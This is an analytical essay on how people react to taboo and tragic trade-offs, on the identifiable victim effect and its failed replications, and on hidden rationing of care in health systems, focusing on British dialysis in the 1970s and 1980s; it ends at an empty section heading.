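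Robert's choice still affected outrage more than how long he took to make it. In the taboo version, choosing the hospital instead of Johnny raised average outrage by about 3 points, while deliberating slowly raised it by 1.25. The effect of deliberation depended strongly on the kind of trade-off (partial eta squared is about 0.20, by the same calculation as before). The gap was smaller for participants' wish to punish Robert, for instance by dismissing him, which averaged 3.01 in the taboo version and 2.67 in the tragic one.

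Participants also said how willing they were to help a campaign for organ donation. Those who had read the taboo version were more willing than those who had read the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06), especially if Robert had thought for a long time. This is better evidence of moral cleansing than the first experiment provides. The problem in the tragic version is a shortage of donors, so people who merely wanted to be useful should have been at least as willing after reading it.

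One flaw in the experiment is that Robert's slow decision was always difficult and his quick decision was always easy. Participants may have reacted to the difficulty rather than the time, because struggling to choose between a child and some equipment suggests he came close to choosing the equipment. This matters for real institutions because a hospital that spends six months on a decision to complete a legally required consultation has not struggled in that sense. But hearings and published minutes tend to show officials taking the financial case seriously, which participants in the taboo version seem to have held against Robert.

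Another experiment suggests that officials can lose trust by deliberating openly even when the trade-off is tragic. Tetlock (2000), in *Coping With Trade-Offs*, studied how people respond to politicians who explain their positions on abortion. According to *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post on the chapter, some of the politicians denied that there was any trade-off, some admitted one, and others also explained why both sides had a point. The more complex the explanation, the less the politician's own side trusted him. His opponents did not like him any better, and only people who were deeply ambivalent themselves preferred politicians who gave complex explanations.

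People who sympathize with both sides of the abortion debate see a clash between two sacred values. A committed supporter of either side probably sees only one sacred value, and so thinks a politician who weighs both sides is bargaining with it. An official who explains a hard choice to the public therefore can't expect everyone to see the same kind of trade-off.

People can also make an offensive trade-off comfortably until somebody points it out. In the fourth experiment of the 2000 paper, participants played insurance agents and set a price for fire cover in a high-risk neighbourhood, where the company needed to charge $1,000 to make a fair profit. Some of them then learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk zone were black, compared with 10% in the low-risk zone. After hearing this, 27 of 52 racial liberals lowered their price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives.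 The same residents would have paid the original price, but the liberals had not objected to it when they knew only the fire risk. Participants also read in the instructions that some decision-makers feel a need to change their price at this point, which may have prompted a few of the changes.

### What it is like to decide

The people who judged Robert were evaluating someone else's decision, whereas Hanselmann and Tanner asked 84 students in Zurich to make decisions themselves. In one taboo scenario, students imagined leading a village council and chose between flood protection and improving the look of the village square. A tragic scenario set safety at work against environmental protection, and the routine one was a choice between two job offers.

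The students found the taboo decisions easiest. On a seven-point scale of difficulty, these averaged 2.34, compared with 2.89 for the routine decision and 5.25 for the tragic ones. The order was the same in a second experiment with 130 students (3.11, 3.77 and 4.64). Taboo decisions felt slightly more unpleasant than routine ones in the first experiment, but the difference was not statistically significant in the second.

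These results fit Hanselmann and Tanner's idea that a sacred value spares people from having to weigh trade-offs. *What's bad is easy*, a 2007 paper by Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, also found that people judge taboo questions easily and with little thought, but feel bad about them.

But a simpler explanation is that the flood decision had a more obvious answer than the job decision. In the first experiment, almost all the students put flood protection before the village square, while they were more evenly split between the two jobs. Choosing flood protection over a prettier square is easy whether or not people regard safety as sacred. Both experiments also used the job offers as their only routine decision, so the finding that taboo decisions are easier than routine ones depends heavily on how hard that one choice was.

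The health board's decision about the $6 million is harder than the village square case because a leaking hospital roof is also a real problem, and a conscientious board member may well struggle with it. The experiment with Robert suggests that the public would prefer her to find the decision easy, and would think worse of her if she said how long she had agonised over it.

People also avoid taboo trade-offs when they spend their own money. In *The price of not putting a price on love*, McGraw, Davis and colleagues (2016) studied purchases for weddings and funerals. People chose more expensive, better items over cheaper ones that appealed to them equally, and they were less inclined to look for lower prices or haggle. They may therefore pay more because they refuse to compare love with money.

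### Changing the description

If outrage depends on how people classify an exchange, an official might reduce the outrage by describing the exchange differently. She can do this in two quite different ways.

One way to hide a taboo trade-off is to use vague wording that leaves out information. A board that says it has "weighed the costs and benefits" of 800 dialysis places has not mentioned that the costs include 200 deaths. *Scientific American* suggested that this kind of wording could have this effect.

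The other approach is to present the exchange as tragic or routine, which can add information. If Robert's equipment really would save other patients, the tragic description is more accurate than the taboo one. People who calm down when they hear it are fooled only if it is false, for instance because the money is really going on office furniture.

Organ sales are the best-known test of how far opposition to a taboo trade-off can be weakened. *Tetlock and Taboo* reports figures from Tetlock's chapter, in which 90% of respondents opposed markets in organs and in babies for adoption. They objected mainly that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperation would drive the poor to sell, and that there might be other ways to solve the shortage. Opposition fell to 60% when Tetlock asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers for buying, that everyone had a high guaranteed income,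 and that every method other than a market had failed.

A third of the opponents dropped their objection, assuming nobody changed their mind in the other direction. Tetlock changed the proposal itself as well as its description, so this does not show that clever wording can overcome a taboo. Someone who opposes organ sales because they exploit the poor has good reason to reconsider once the poor are protected. The 60% who still objected may hold a value that no safeguard can satisfy, or they may just doubt that any government would provide the safeguards.

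McGraw and colleagues came closer to testing wording alone. Some Catholic churches in the United States receive more requests for Masses than their priests can say, so they send some of the requests to priests in India, along with part of the donations. The researchers described this practice to 101 students. Average distress was 2.81 among students who read that it does not matter to God who says the Mass, 3.78 among those who read that the Church was matching supply with demand, and 4.00 among those given no justification. The religious justification lowered distress by about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, while the economic one made no significant difference.

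In another study, 193 students read one of the two justifications while keeping an eight-digit number in mind. When the eight digits were identical, and so easy to remember, the religious wording reduced distress by 0.61 points compared with the economic wording. When the digits differed, the reduction was 1.50 points. The article reports this increase as significant at p < 0.001, but its F value of 4.1 corresponds to about p = 0.04, so the evidence is weaker than reported. If the effect is real, a soothing description works best on people who are too busy to examine it, which includes most citizens when a hospital publishes its budget.

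In later studies in the same article, on the price of medicines, McGraw and his co-authors found that talk of shared benefit became less effective once people were alert to attempts at persuasion, while plain commercial reasons became more acceptable. Johar (2005), commenting on earlier experiments by McGraw and Tetlock, had argued that reactions depend on the motives people see behind an offer. A hospital that calls its cuts "caring for the whole community" may therefore do worse with a hostile journalist than one that admits it has run out of money.

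McGraw and his co-authors also mention two real drug companies. Abbott Laboratories raised the price of one drug by 400%, and doctors called for a boycott, which the company fended off by saying it needed the money for research. Genentech charged $100,000 for its cancer drug Avastin, and critics attacked it after an executive justified the price by citing the value of innovation and new therapies. The different reactions fit the experiments, but the two cases differed in company, drug and price as well as in explanation.

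### From invented administrators to real hospitals

The best-supported finding is that people object to market reasoning where they expect communal sharing. It appears in studies of organs, churches and medicines, and among older adults as well as students. Tetlock co-wrote the church and medicine studies as well as the original ones, so they are not independent confirmations. A different team ran the Zurich experiments, but these examined how a decision feels to the person making it. None of the later studies repeats the comparison between Robert deciding quickly and Robert deciding slowly.

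The evidence for moral cleansing was mixed even in the 2000 paper. The researchers thought that people who had already condemned an offender might feel less need to cleanse themselves, but two tests found no sign of this. In the insurance experiment, participants who had used the offensive statistics became more interested in a rally for racial equality, as the model predicts, but also in helping to find a missing student. That fits a rival theory that any good deed can repair a person's self-image.

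Participants may also exaggerate their outrage to look decent. McGraw and his co-authors tried to check this by asking the students who had read about the Masses to rate consumer products. Those who had not seen the religious justification more strongly preferred soap, toothpaste and other cleaning products to products such as batteries and Post-it notes, as if they felt dirty. The difference was modest (0.43 standard deviations) and only just statistically significant, and a preference for cleaning products is a very indirect sign of moral distress.

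Saying that one is angry also takes no effort. In another study, 863 adults read about a drug company that either set prices by what the product was worth to customers or offered a lower price to people on low incomes. The first policy made people much more likely to say they would complain to friends (a difference of 1.10 standard deviations). The difference shrank as the action became more demanding, to 0.87 for asking a doctor for a generic drug and 0.38 for volunteering in a letter-writing campaign, and these were still only intentions. A hospital that expects a real campaign because of such surveys may be overestimating the danger, although a few determined families can do more damage than many mildly annoyed people.

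Robert also decides alone, and every participant knows which options he weighed. In the dialysis example, an angry family would first have to work out whether to blame the board or the committee. The experiments measure how people react to a trade-off once they have seen it, but not how often they would notice it.

A real board has to choose between announcing the trade-off now and hiding it at the risk of exposure later. The experiments with Robert measure only how people react to an announced trade-off. A researcher could test both by adding a third Robert, who tells Johnny's parents that a transplant is medically unsuitable and whose real reason comes out a year later. If participants were angrier with him than with the Robert who openly chose the equipment, honesty would be the safer policy for any hospital that expects to be found out.

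## Identified lives and statistical lives

In the experiment with Robert, Johnny is an identified life, while the patients whom the hospital's new equipment would save are statistical lives. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to this difference in a 1968 essay, and *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) begins with his example. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with small change. But if Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and a few more patients will die as a result, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

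Calabresi returned to the same contrast in 1985. *Pricelessness and Life* (Keating 2005) reports that he worried about spending millions of dollars on clearly identified people in immediate danger when the same money would protect many more people if spent on general safety. In the economist Robert Frank's version of Schelling's point, quoted by Econlib, a community may spend millions to rescue one person from a mine but refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year.

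Psychologists call this pattern the identifiable victim effect, meaning that people do more for known victims than for the same number of unknown ones. Most of their experiments test whether individuals behave this way when they give money to strangers. Schelling and Calabresi were mainly interested in what communities and governments do, which is harder to test.

### Six patients or a screening programme

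Suppose a health authority has £6 million left. It can pay for operations for six named patients, who will otherwise die, or it can screen 100,000 people for a disease. Screening lowers each person's chance of dying of the disease from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

100,000 people × (5 − 2) ÷ 10,000 = 30 deaths averted

The operations cost £1 million per life saved, and the screening £200,000. If the authority chooses the operations, 24 more people will die than if it chooses the screening.

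The six patients have families, surgeons and perhaps a local newspaper on their side. The 30 people whom screening would save cannot organise, because they do not know who they are. Each of the 100,000 has only a three in 10,000 chance of being saved by screening, and so has little reason to attend a public meeting about it.

The people whom screening would save can't be identified afterwards either. If the authority does not screen, about 50 of the 100,000 will die of the disease. Screening would have saved 30 of them, but no bereaved family can tell whether its relative was one of the 30. If the authority does screen, the people it saves will never know that they would have died. An official who funds the operations may meet six grateful families, while one who funds the screening is more likely to hear complaints about false alarms.

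Statistical victims sometimes have advocates. A charity for the disease may campaign for screening, and so may the company that makes the scanners. But neither can point to a particular patient who will die next month if the authority rejects screening.

The wording of the proposal also matters. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* describes two ways of valuing a programme like this one. An analyst can put a value on each life, often based on the person's future earnings, and multiply it by 30. Or she can ask what the 100,000 people would pay to reduce their own risk. The screening costs £60 per person, so it is worth buying if they would pay at least that much on average for a reduction of 3 in 10,000 in their risk of death. The arithmetic is the same as before (£60 ÷ 0.0003 = £200,000), but the question now resembles one about an ordinary purchase, with no explicit price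 on a life.

### Why a known victim might matter more

Jenni and Loewenstein list four differences between identified and statistical victims that might explain the effect.

One possible reason people respond more strongly to identified victims is vividness. The public sees photographs of the trapped child and interviews with her parents, and Schelling thought that people care more when they know more. Another possible reason is certainty. The child will die unless somebody acts, whereas a forecast of 30 deaths might turn out to be 22 or 37, and people tend to give extra weight to certain outcomes.

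A less obvious possible reason people favor identified victims is that a rescue can save a larger share of the group at risk. Ten deaths among ten people seem worse than ten deaths in a whole country. An identified victim is a group of one, so rescuing that person saves 100% of the group.

The remaining candidate explanation is whether the decision comes before or after the event that puts somebody in danger. After the event, it is easier to ask who is to blame and harder to talk about cost-effectiveness.

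To separate these causes, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one respect and showed them to 127 people, mostly students. Eighty-six rated the importance of each story separately, and the other 41 compared the two versions directly. People were no keener to rescue a victim described as a young secretary on her way to visit her parents than an anonymous accident victim. In the separate ratings, 26 people rated certain deaths as more important than uncertain ones, 6 did the opposite, and the rest were indifferent. This difference mostly disappeared in the direct comparisons (11 against 8).

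The proportion of the group that would be saved made the clearest difference. Of the 86 people who gave ratings, 44 thought it more important to save 25 out of 25 people who die at one road junction than 25 out of 50,000 who die on all the country's roads, and 13 thought the opposite. When people compared the two directly, the split was 21 to 3, so they apparently endorsed the preference even when they could see that the number of lives was equal.

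A second study, with 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport, again found no effect of vividness, even though some participants saw a photograph of a man trapped under a collapsed car park. Participants gave higher priority to saving two pedestrians out of four than two out of 1,700, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.06). Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of the group saved might account for the whole effect. That conclusion is too strong for the evidence, because a programme that prevents every death at one junction may simply sound more likely to work.

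Their test of timing was also incomplete, because it varied whether the person in danger had been exposed but not whether the victim had been determined. In both studies, that person was already a particular individual, such as a hiker who would reach a poisoned spring tomorrow or had reached it yesterday.

*Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested this directly with a game at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student received $10, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Those who still had their money could give some of it to a student who had lost. Some givers drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was.

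Givers who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, against $2.12 for those who had not (p = 0.02). In a follow-up, the researchers paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 for a survey and then invited them to give some of it towards a house for a poor family. A letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen one or that it would choose one later. Donations averaged $2.93 and $2.33 respectively (p = 0.05). Neither group knew which family would benefit, so sympathy for one family's circumstances cannot explain the difference. Both results are fairly close to the threshold for significance, though, and the sums were small.

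### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Most later experiments identified the victim much more fully. In the best known, reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people gave considerably more after seeing a photograph of Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, than after reading how many people needed help.

A 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 results of this kind. The average correlation between identifying the victim and helping was 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The average was 0.10 for a single identified victim and −0.09 for an identified group, so identifying a group may have reduced how much people helped.

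Published averages like this may also be too high, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. The meta-analysis found little evidence of this bias. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed its data in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found moderate evidence of publication bias, and estimated the corrected correlation at 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

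The size of that correction depends partly on the statistical method. *Replication Index's Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises this type of analysis for pulling estimates towards zero twice. The analysis first assumes that large effects are unlikely, then averages its estimate with models in which the effect is exactly zero. A true effect of 0.20 could shrink to 0.10 at the first step and to 0.05 at the second. An average near zero can also hide real effects in opposite directions, and the 41 results varied a good deal. But the three studies best able to detect a small effect also found almost nothing. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of 0.004. The method is therefore probably not the main reason the estimate is low.

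New experiments have had similar results. When Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 study, they found no effect. The entry for that study in a database of replications, *FORRT's Sympathy and callousness*, gives a partial eta squared of .000, with a confidence interval whose upper bound is .003.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans. Participants read about either one sick child or eight who would die without a drug costing $500,000, and some also saw names, ages and photographs. They then said how much of an imaginary $5 payment they would donate. Neither the identifying details nor the number of children affected the amount. The original study let people name any amount, but in this one nobody could offer more than $5 and many chose the maximum, so it may have missed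 differences in how much people were willing to give.

Other experiments suggest that stronger feelings do not always lead to larger donations. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child made people more emotional but did not make them willing to give more. In one study, parents' personal letter to a child who had died of cancer raised less than a plain description of a hospital's work.

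So a name and a photograph probably do little to increase donations on average. This is less surprising given that Jenni and Loewenstein found no evidence in 1997 that vividness mattered. The failed replications are weaker evidence about the other proposed causes. The meta-analysis excluded the 1997 and 2003 studies because they measured something else or did not involve real victims, so the finding that people give more once the victim has been determined is neither refuted nor well confirmed.

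### Do institutions still favour identified people?

A donor in an experiment gives away a few dollars of her own, and nobody will criticise her if she keeps them. An official deciding whether to fund an operation is dealing with public money, and if she refuses, she may have to face the patient's mother on television. That prospect could lead her to favour the patient even if photographs of patients have no effect on her.

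In another question, which came closer to her position, Jenni and Loewenstein asked the travellers at Pittsburgh airport to imagine running a hospital with a tight budget. Some imagined refusing an expensive experimental treatment for a child with lead poisoning, which had a 0.1% chance of saving his life. Others imagined refusing to test all the children in the area, where there was a 0.1% chance that any child would be exposed to a fatal dose. In both stories a child then died. People felt more responsible for the child in the hospital, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjusting for each person's general level of concern. This difference may not be due to identification alone, because a hospital also has a special duty to its own patients.

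In 1987 an eighteen-month-old girl, Jessica McClure, was trapped in a well in Texas for 58 hours, and rescuers assumed that cost did not matter. Strangers sent her family over $700,000. Most of this money seems to have come in the months after she was safe, though people often cite it as the price of saving an identified life. The following year, several countries spent millions rescuing three grey whales from the Arctic ice while the Japanese whaling industry was spending millions killing other whales.

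Special funding rules are better evidence than rescues because they commit a government to years of spending. The 1972 law on dialysis gave people with kidney failure coverage that most other patients under 65 did not get. Identified patients helped to win both this law (the man who underwent dialysis before a committee) and the 1983 order on liver transplants (the army captain's daughter). Both rules then applied to patients who had not yet been identified.

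But these are cases that people remember, and nobody keeps a similar list of identified patients whom hospitals quietly turned away. Average costs give a less clear picture. By 1982, published estimates put the cost of home dialysis at about $50,000 per year of life. Ten years would cost $500,000, which falls within the $300,000 to $1 million that the American government then used as the value of one statistical life. A kidney transplant cost about $10,000 per year of life. On those figures, society was not obviously paying extra for identified kidney patients, although the government might have paid more if the treatments had cost more.

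A rescue may be expensive for reasons other than the victim being identified. In one list of life-saving programmes from 1968, medical check-ups for driving licence applicants cost about 160 times as much per death avoided as seat belts did, though both protect statistical lives. The lack of coordination behind that difference may also explain some of the gap between what governments spend to rescue a miner and what they spend on a guardrail.

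The institutional pattern is therefore plausible and supported by good examples, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. A better test would follow one authority's decisions over several years and compare the highest price it agreed to pay for a named patient with the lowest price at which it refused a preventive programme.

### Whether identified people have a stronger claim

The authority must choose how to spend its £6 million even if psychologists cannot explain its preference. One argument for treating the six patients is that the authority should compare individual claims and favour the strongest. Each patient will certainly die without the operation, while no one among the 100,000 would lose more than a three in 10,000 chance of survival, so each patient has a stronger claim than anyone in the larger group.

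Keating defends a related idea in accident law. He argues that it is unfair to put anyone's life in significant danger for trivial gains to others, however many people benefit, and that only something of comparable value can justify the danger. This would rule out letting the six patients die so that a million drivers could have smoother roads. It is much less clear that it rules out the screening, which would also save lives.

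Jenni and Loewenstein cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who replies to people who value identified lives more highly that every victim is identified in the end. The screening programme saves about 30 people from death and leaves most of the 100,000 unaffected, rather than giving everyone a small benefit. If the authority refuses them, those 30 lose as much as any of the patients, and their claim is weaker only if ignorance of their names counts against them. Viscusi's reply needs one qualification here, because nobody will ever know which 30 of the 50 dead would have lived with screening. But each of the 50 families could say that its relative had lost a 60% chance of survival.

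The same figures show why the share of a group that a policy saves is a doubtful guide to whether to adopt it. Screening saves 60% of the people who would otherwise die of the disease, or 0.03% of the people who attend. Both numbers are correct, so an official could choose whichever suited her. Jenni and Loewenstein object to basing policy on the reference group for this reason, though they suggest that disasters striking one family or one small place may be an exception.

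Someone could accept that the 30 have equal claims and still deny that 30 claims outweigh six. The philosopher Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. He rejects the common view that one ought to save the five. If he is right, the authority loses its simplest reason for choosing the screening. But his argument gives the authority no reason to prefer the patients, because all six people in his example are equally certain to die without the drug.

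Another defence of rescue concerns how a refusal affects everyone else. The philosopher Allan Gibbard thinks it immoral not to act when identifiable lives can be saved, and Calabresi and Bobbitt thought such refusals damage the belief that life is beyond price. According to Frank, Schelling did not find the disparity irrational either, since accepting a small risk on the road is quite different from abandoning a known person in distress. These considerations matter, and many people would hate to live in a place that left miners underground to save money. But in the screening example, the authority would sacrifice 24 lives to carry out the rescue. The defence is more convincing when a rescue is rare and the money would otherwise go to something less important than screening.

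Some analysts would give identified and statistical lives different official values. Jenni and Loewenstein warn that campaigners would then have a reason to publicize the identifiable victims their own policy would save, and to point out that nobody knows whom a rival policy would help. Bringing the values closer together also has a risk. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic note that people who correct the inconsistency might become less generous to identified victims rather than more generous to statistical ones.

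### Refusing before anyone is ill

The six patients were once statistical lives. In January, the health authority may know from past years that about six people will need the £1 million operation, but not who they will be. If it waits until October, when the patients have been identified, it has to refuse six particular people. It can avoid this by deciding in January not to offer the operation. When the six fall ill, their doctors can then truthfully tell them that the region does not provide it.

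The same people die whether the authority decides in January to provide no operations or turns patients away later. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, the January decision is a first-order decision, and it spares any committee the second-order decision about who gets an operation. Jenni and Loewenstein quote the legal scholar Clayton Gillette and the economist Thomas Hopkins, who observe that once a victim is known, people can no longer "withdraw to a naked statistical analysis" of what a rescue would cost. People can still do so in January, because the patients are not yet known.

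Large projects accept statistical deaths without anybody planning to conceal anything. Calabresi's example, which Keating reprints, is the road tunnel under Mont Blanc. Its builders went ahead although past experience suggested that about one worker would die for every kilometre, and they did not know which workers those would be. If one of them had been trapped alive under a rockfall, the builders would presumably have stopped digging and spent whatever it took to reach him.

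An early decision can also be fairer. Suppose the six patients will come from the same 100,000 people who would attend the screening, and in January everyone is equally likely to be one of the six. Paying for the operations lowers each person's risk of death by 0.6 in 10,000, and paying for the screening lowers it by 3 in 10,000. Everyone has reason to choose the screening, including the six who will later wish the authority had chosen otherwise. This argument fails if some people already know they are likely to need the operation, for example because they were born with a heart defect. People who face no such risk would outvote them.

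The January decision is concealment only if people cannot find out its effects. An authority could publish the decision along with the six expected deaths and the 30 that screening will prevent. Or it could delete one line from a list of services, and the patients might never learn that it had made a decision.

Refusing care earlier, in the budget, does not always keep the refusal out of sight, because statistical victims become identified ones. Oregon's plan to ration care for poor patients was partly an attempt to shift money from patients such as transplant candidates to those such as pregnant women who needed prenatal care. After the state cut transplant funding, it refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant for a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia. His family's search for money and his death made national news, and the state had to defend a budget decision as though it had been a decision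 about him.

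## How health systems ration without saying so

Oregon had to defend its decision about transplants because it had written the decision down. Most public health systems limit care without a written rule that a patient could show to a reporter. Locock (1998), in *Explicit Rationing within the NHS Quasi-Market*, lists the usual methods in Britain's National Health Service (NHS): fixed budgets, waiting lists, uneven supply between regions and specialties, and doctors' decisions about individual patients. She writes that people may notice some rationing, but the choices between particular patients stay largely hidden.

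### Six ways to withhold care

Besides Locock's methods, health systems can ration by setting a high bar for seeing a specialist or by giving everyone a weaker version of the treatment, and each method leaves different evidence.

| Method | Who decides | What the patient hears | What record remains | How someone could discover the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Ministers and managers | Usually nothing | A total that mentions no patients | Compare the number of patients the money covers with the number who fall ill |
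| Waiting list | Managers set the capacity, doctors the order | That she is on the list | Dates of joining, treatment or death | Count the people who die or become too ill while waiting |
| Referral threshold | A general practitioner or general hospital doctor | That a specialist could not help, or nothing | A note at the surgery, and nothing at the specialist's unit | Show many doctors the same cases |
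| Dilution | Doctors and ward managers | That she is getting treatment, which is true | An ordinary record of care | Compare her care with the best available |
| Uneven regional supply | Regional authorities, often by repeating last year's budget | What her local hospital offers | Treatment totals for each region | Compare regions with similar needs |
| Clinical judgment | The specialist | That the treatment would not suit her | A medical reason in her notes | Ask a specialist who has no shortage |

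The other methods mostly follow from the fixed budget. The economist Breyer, in *Implicit versus Explicit Rationing of Health Services*, points out that a government with exact rules about who can claim which treatment has to pay every valid claim, so it cannot fix its spending in advance. If it fixes the total instead, someone else, usually a doctor, has to decide who goes without. Even a fully public budget does not show which patients were refused treatment.

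A waiting list is harder to hide because patients know they are waiting, though they may not know whether they will ever be treated. *Models of Health Care Rationing* (Schmidt, 2003) describes patients who die waiting and others whose condition worsens until treatment is pointless. Both outcomes save money, whether or not anyone planned them.

Doctors vary widely in how readily they refer patients. In *Factors influencing general practitioner referral of patients developing end-stage renal failure* (2006), Montgomery, McGee and colleagues showed 32 written cases to 51 randomly selected general practitioners (GPs) in Ireland. The number of patients each GP referred ranged from none to all 32, with a median of 15. A patient's chance of referral therefore depended heavily on her GP. These figures alone do not explain the variation, because a GP who refers nobody may want to spare the hospital's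 budget or may not know what dialysis can do.

Hospitals can also ration by sending patients elsewhere. Schmidt describes German hospitals that sent people to supposedly better-equipped places, which might also turn them away. Each hospital could then record a redirection instead of a refusal.

Dilution gives every patient some care, but less than doctors know would help. Patients might get a shorter consultation, a second-best drug or an early discharge. They have no refusal to complain about. Dilution does not always save money. Schmidt notes that patients who leave hospital too soon relapse more often, which can make their treatment more expensive in the end.

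When supply varies by region, doctors don't have to turn patients away while a machine stands idle. But Breyer argues that a large country can hardly match capacity to need in every region, so equally ill people get different treatment depending on where they live. Anyone with the regional totals can detect this disparity after adjusting for age and illness.

Clinical judgment is the hardest of the six to check. If a specialist writes "not suitable for dialysis" because the unit is full, the patient's notes support the false explanation.

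### Kidney failure in Britain

Schmidt calls Britain the country best known for this kind of rationing. He considers *The Painful Prescription* (1984), by the economist Henry Aaron and the physician William Schwartz, the classic study of it. Schwartz and Aaron (1984) also warned in a journal article, *Rationing Hospital Care*, that American doctors and patients might soon have to live with spending limits too. For *Life and Death in a Welfare State*, the political scientist Halper (1985) studied kidney failure more closely, interviewing officials and doctors.

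In 1982 France, West Germany and Italy each had between 234 and 250 kidney patients in treatment per million people, while Britain had 160. That year those three countries each started treating between 38 and 47 new patients per million, and Britain started treating 29.5. Spain, Portugal and Greece were all poorer than Britain, but Spain took on more new patients per million, and Portugal and Greece took on about as many.

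The number of people Britain left untreated depends on how many one thinks were suitable. The usual British estimate was 40 new patients per million a year, while American kidney specialists generally said 100. For a population of about 56 million:

(40 − 29.5) × 56 ≈ 590 people a year

(100 − 29.5) × 56 ≈ 3,950 people a year

The lower estimate was largely based on the same age limits that it might have been used to question. The Office of Health Economics' *End Stage Renal* (1980) collected local surveys of how many people doctors judged suitable for treatment. A survey that counted only people under 50 found 28 per million, and one that counted people up to 65 found 52. The surveys covered different places, so age may not explain the whole difference. But if a health service leaves out most people over 60 when it plans for 40 patients per million, it will find few suitable patients over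 60.

The shortage mostly affected older people. Halper reports that those who went untreated in Britain were almost entirely patients over 45 and those with another disease, such as diabetes. According to the Mackinac Center, an American free-market think tank, 35% of British dialysis centres in the late 1970s refused patients over 55, compared with 22% across Europe. Treatment also varied by region, with North West Thames treating patients at almost three times the rate of Wessex.

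No minister announced a limit on dialysis. In the early 1960s the Ministry of Health saw that the treatment was reliable, life-saving and expensive, and decided to start cautiously without promising to expand. It consulted committees of eminent physicians, who were keen to set up a programme and recommended a few excellent centres at teaching hospitals. In Halper's account, their advice gave a financial decision a medical justification, although they acted in good faith. In 1971 the ministry's successor handed the units over to regional authorities with no special funding for growth. According to UK Kidney History's *1980s scaling provision*, fatal outbreaks of hepatitis B in several units between 1966 and 1971 also hindered expansion by making hospitals wary of dialysis.

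Kidney patients need treatment for the rest of their lives, so they quickly use up a fixed budget. Suppose a unit has money for 100 patients and ten of them die each year. It can accept ten new patients a year, no matter how many patients GPs refer. If its budget grows by 8%, roughly the rate at which British treatment grew after 1971, it can accept 18. In *Renal Failure*, Laing (1978) expected Britain to accept only 20 to 25 new patients per million, even after that year's budget paid for 400 extra machines. He wrote that the difficult decisions fell to the staff who met the patients.

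Ministers said much the same. In November 1984 the MP Alfred Morris asked whether health authorities had guidelines for rejecting kidney patients because of their age, employability or parental status. According to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, the minister John Patten replied that accepting a patient was "entirely a matter for the doctor concerned". Halper found that officials held doctors responsible for selecting the patients, while doctors held officials responsible for allocating the money.

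### What doctors told kidney patients

A British patient could not normally see a kidney specialist without a referral, and many GPs saw only one case of kidney failure in ten years. Challah, Wing and colleagues (1984), in *Negative selection of patients for dialysis and transplantation in the United Kingdom*, sent doctors 16 case histories of people with kidney failure and other medical or social problems. Halper quotes a GP who replied that probably none of the 16 would get treatment, although shortages had not been that severe for years. A GP who believed this would have kept declining to refer such patients because of a limit that no longer existed, and the kidney unit would never have heard of them.

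General hospital doctors turned down more patients than GPs did, and some considered more than patients' health. One told Challah and colleagues that he referred patients on merit, but added, "I have made the value judgment as to who is meritorious myself".

Kidney specialists usually explained a refusal as a clinical judgment, but they often disagreed about which patients were suitable. When eight clinicians in a Glasgow unit classified 100 invented patients, they were unanimous about only 32. Mehlman describes an exercise with 25 British specialists and 40 patients. Six of the patients whom the specialists rejected most often were modelled on real people whose treatment had succeeded. This evidence shows that judgments of suitability left plenty of room for money to influence refusals, though it does not prove that money influenced any particular one, since doctors disagree about other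 diseases too.

Some of the medical criteria were also strange. In 1967 a leading specialist wrote that patients needed a job to do well on dialysis, reasoning that only a minority wished to live on charity. Nobody appears to have tested this, and many people on dialysis were too ill or too busy with treatment to work.

The most direct evidence of deception comes from A. J. Wing, a kidney specialist and one of Challah's co-authors. He told *The Times* in 1980 that some doctors had to lie to older patients, telling them "their hearts are too dodgy to stand the strain of dialysis". He said the lie made both patients and doctors more comfortable. Wing knew the field, and the admission reflected badly on his profession, so there is little reason to doubt him. But he was speaking of "some of us", and nobody counted the patients they lied to. A GP who sincerely thought dialysis was useless at 60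 would have kept his patient equally ignorant without lying.

Most patients accepted the refusal. In a 1977 survey, only 4% had changed their GP because they were dissatisfied. Doctors told Halper that they sometimes reversed a decision when a patient complained, and he cites Schwartz and Aaron in support. Some of these doctors may just have given in to a distressed family, but a complaint doesn't change a patient's medical condition, so treatment had almost certainly been possible when they refused it.

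Death records were little help in counting refusals of dialysis. Each year they attributed more than 3,000 deaths in England and Wales to kidney failure and another 2,000 to kidney failure of an unspecified kind. But doctors often recorded a more immediate cause, such as heart disease, and death certificates did not show whether anyone had considered dialysis.

The shortage was public knowledge in Britain. Several leading kidney specialists protested openly, and *The Times* ran a headline about 1,000 patients dying because treatment was unavailable. But a man whose doctor had mentioned his heart did not know that he was one of the people dying for lack of dialysis. In the terms of the previous section, the public knew that statistical lives were being lost, but only the doctors knew which identified lives these were.

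### What changed afterwards

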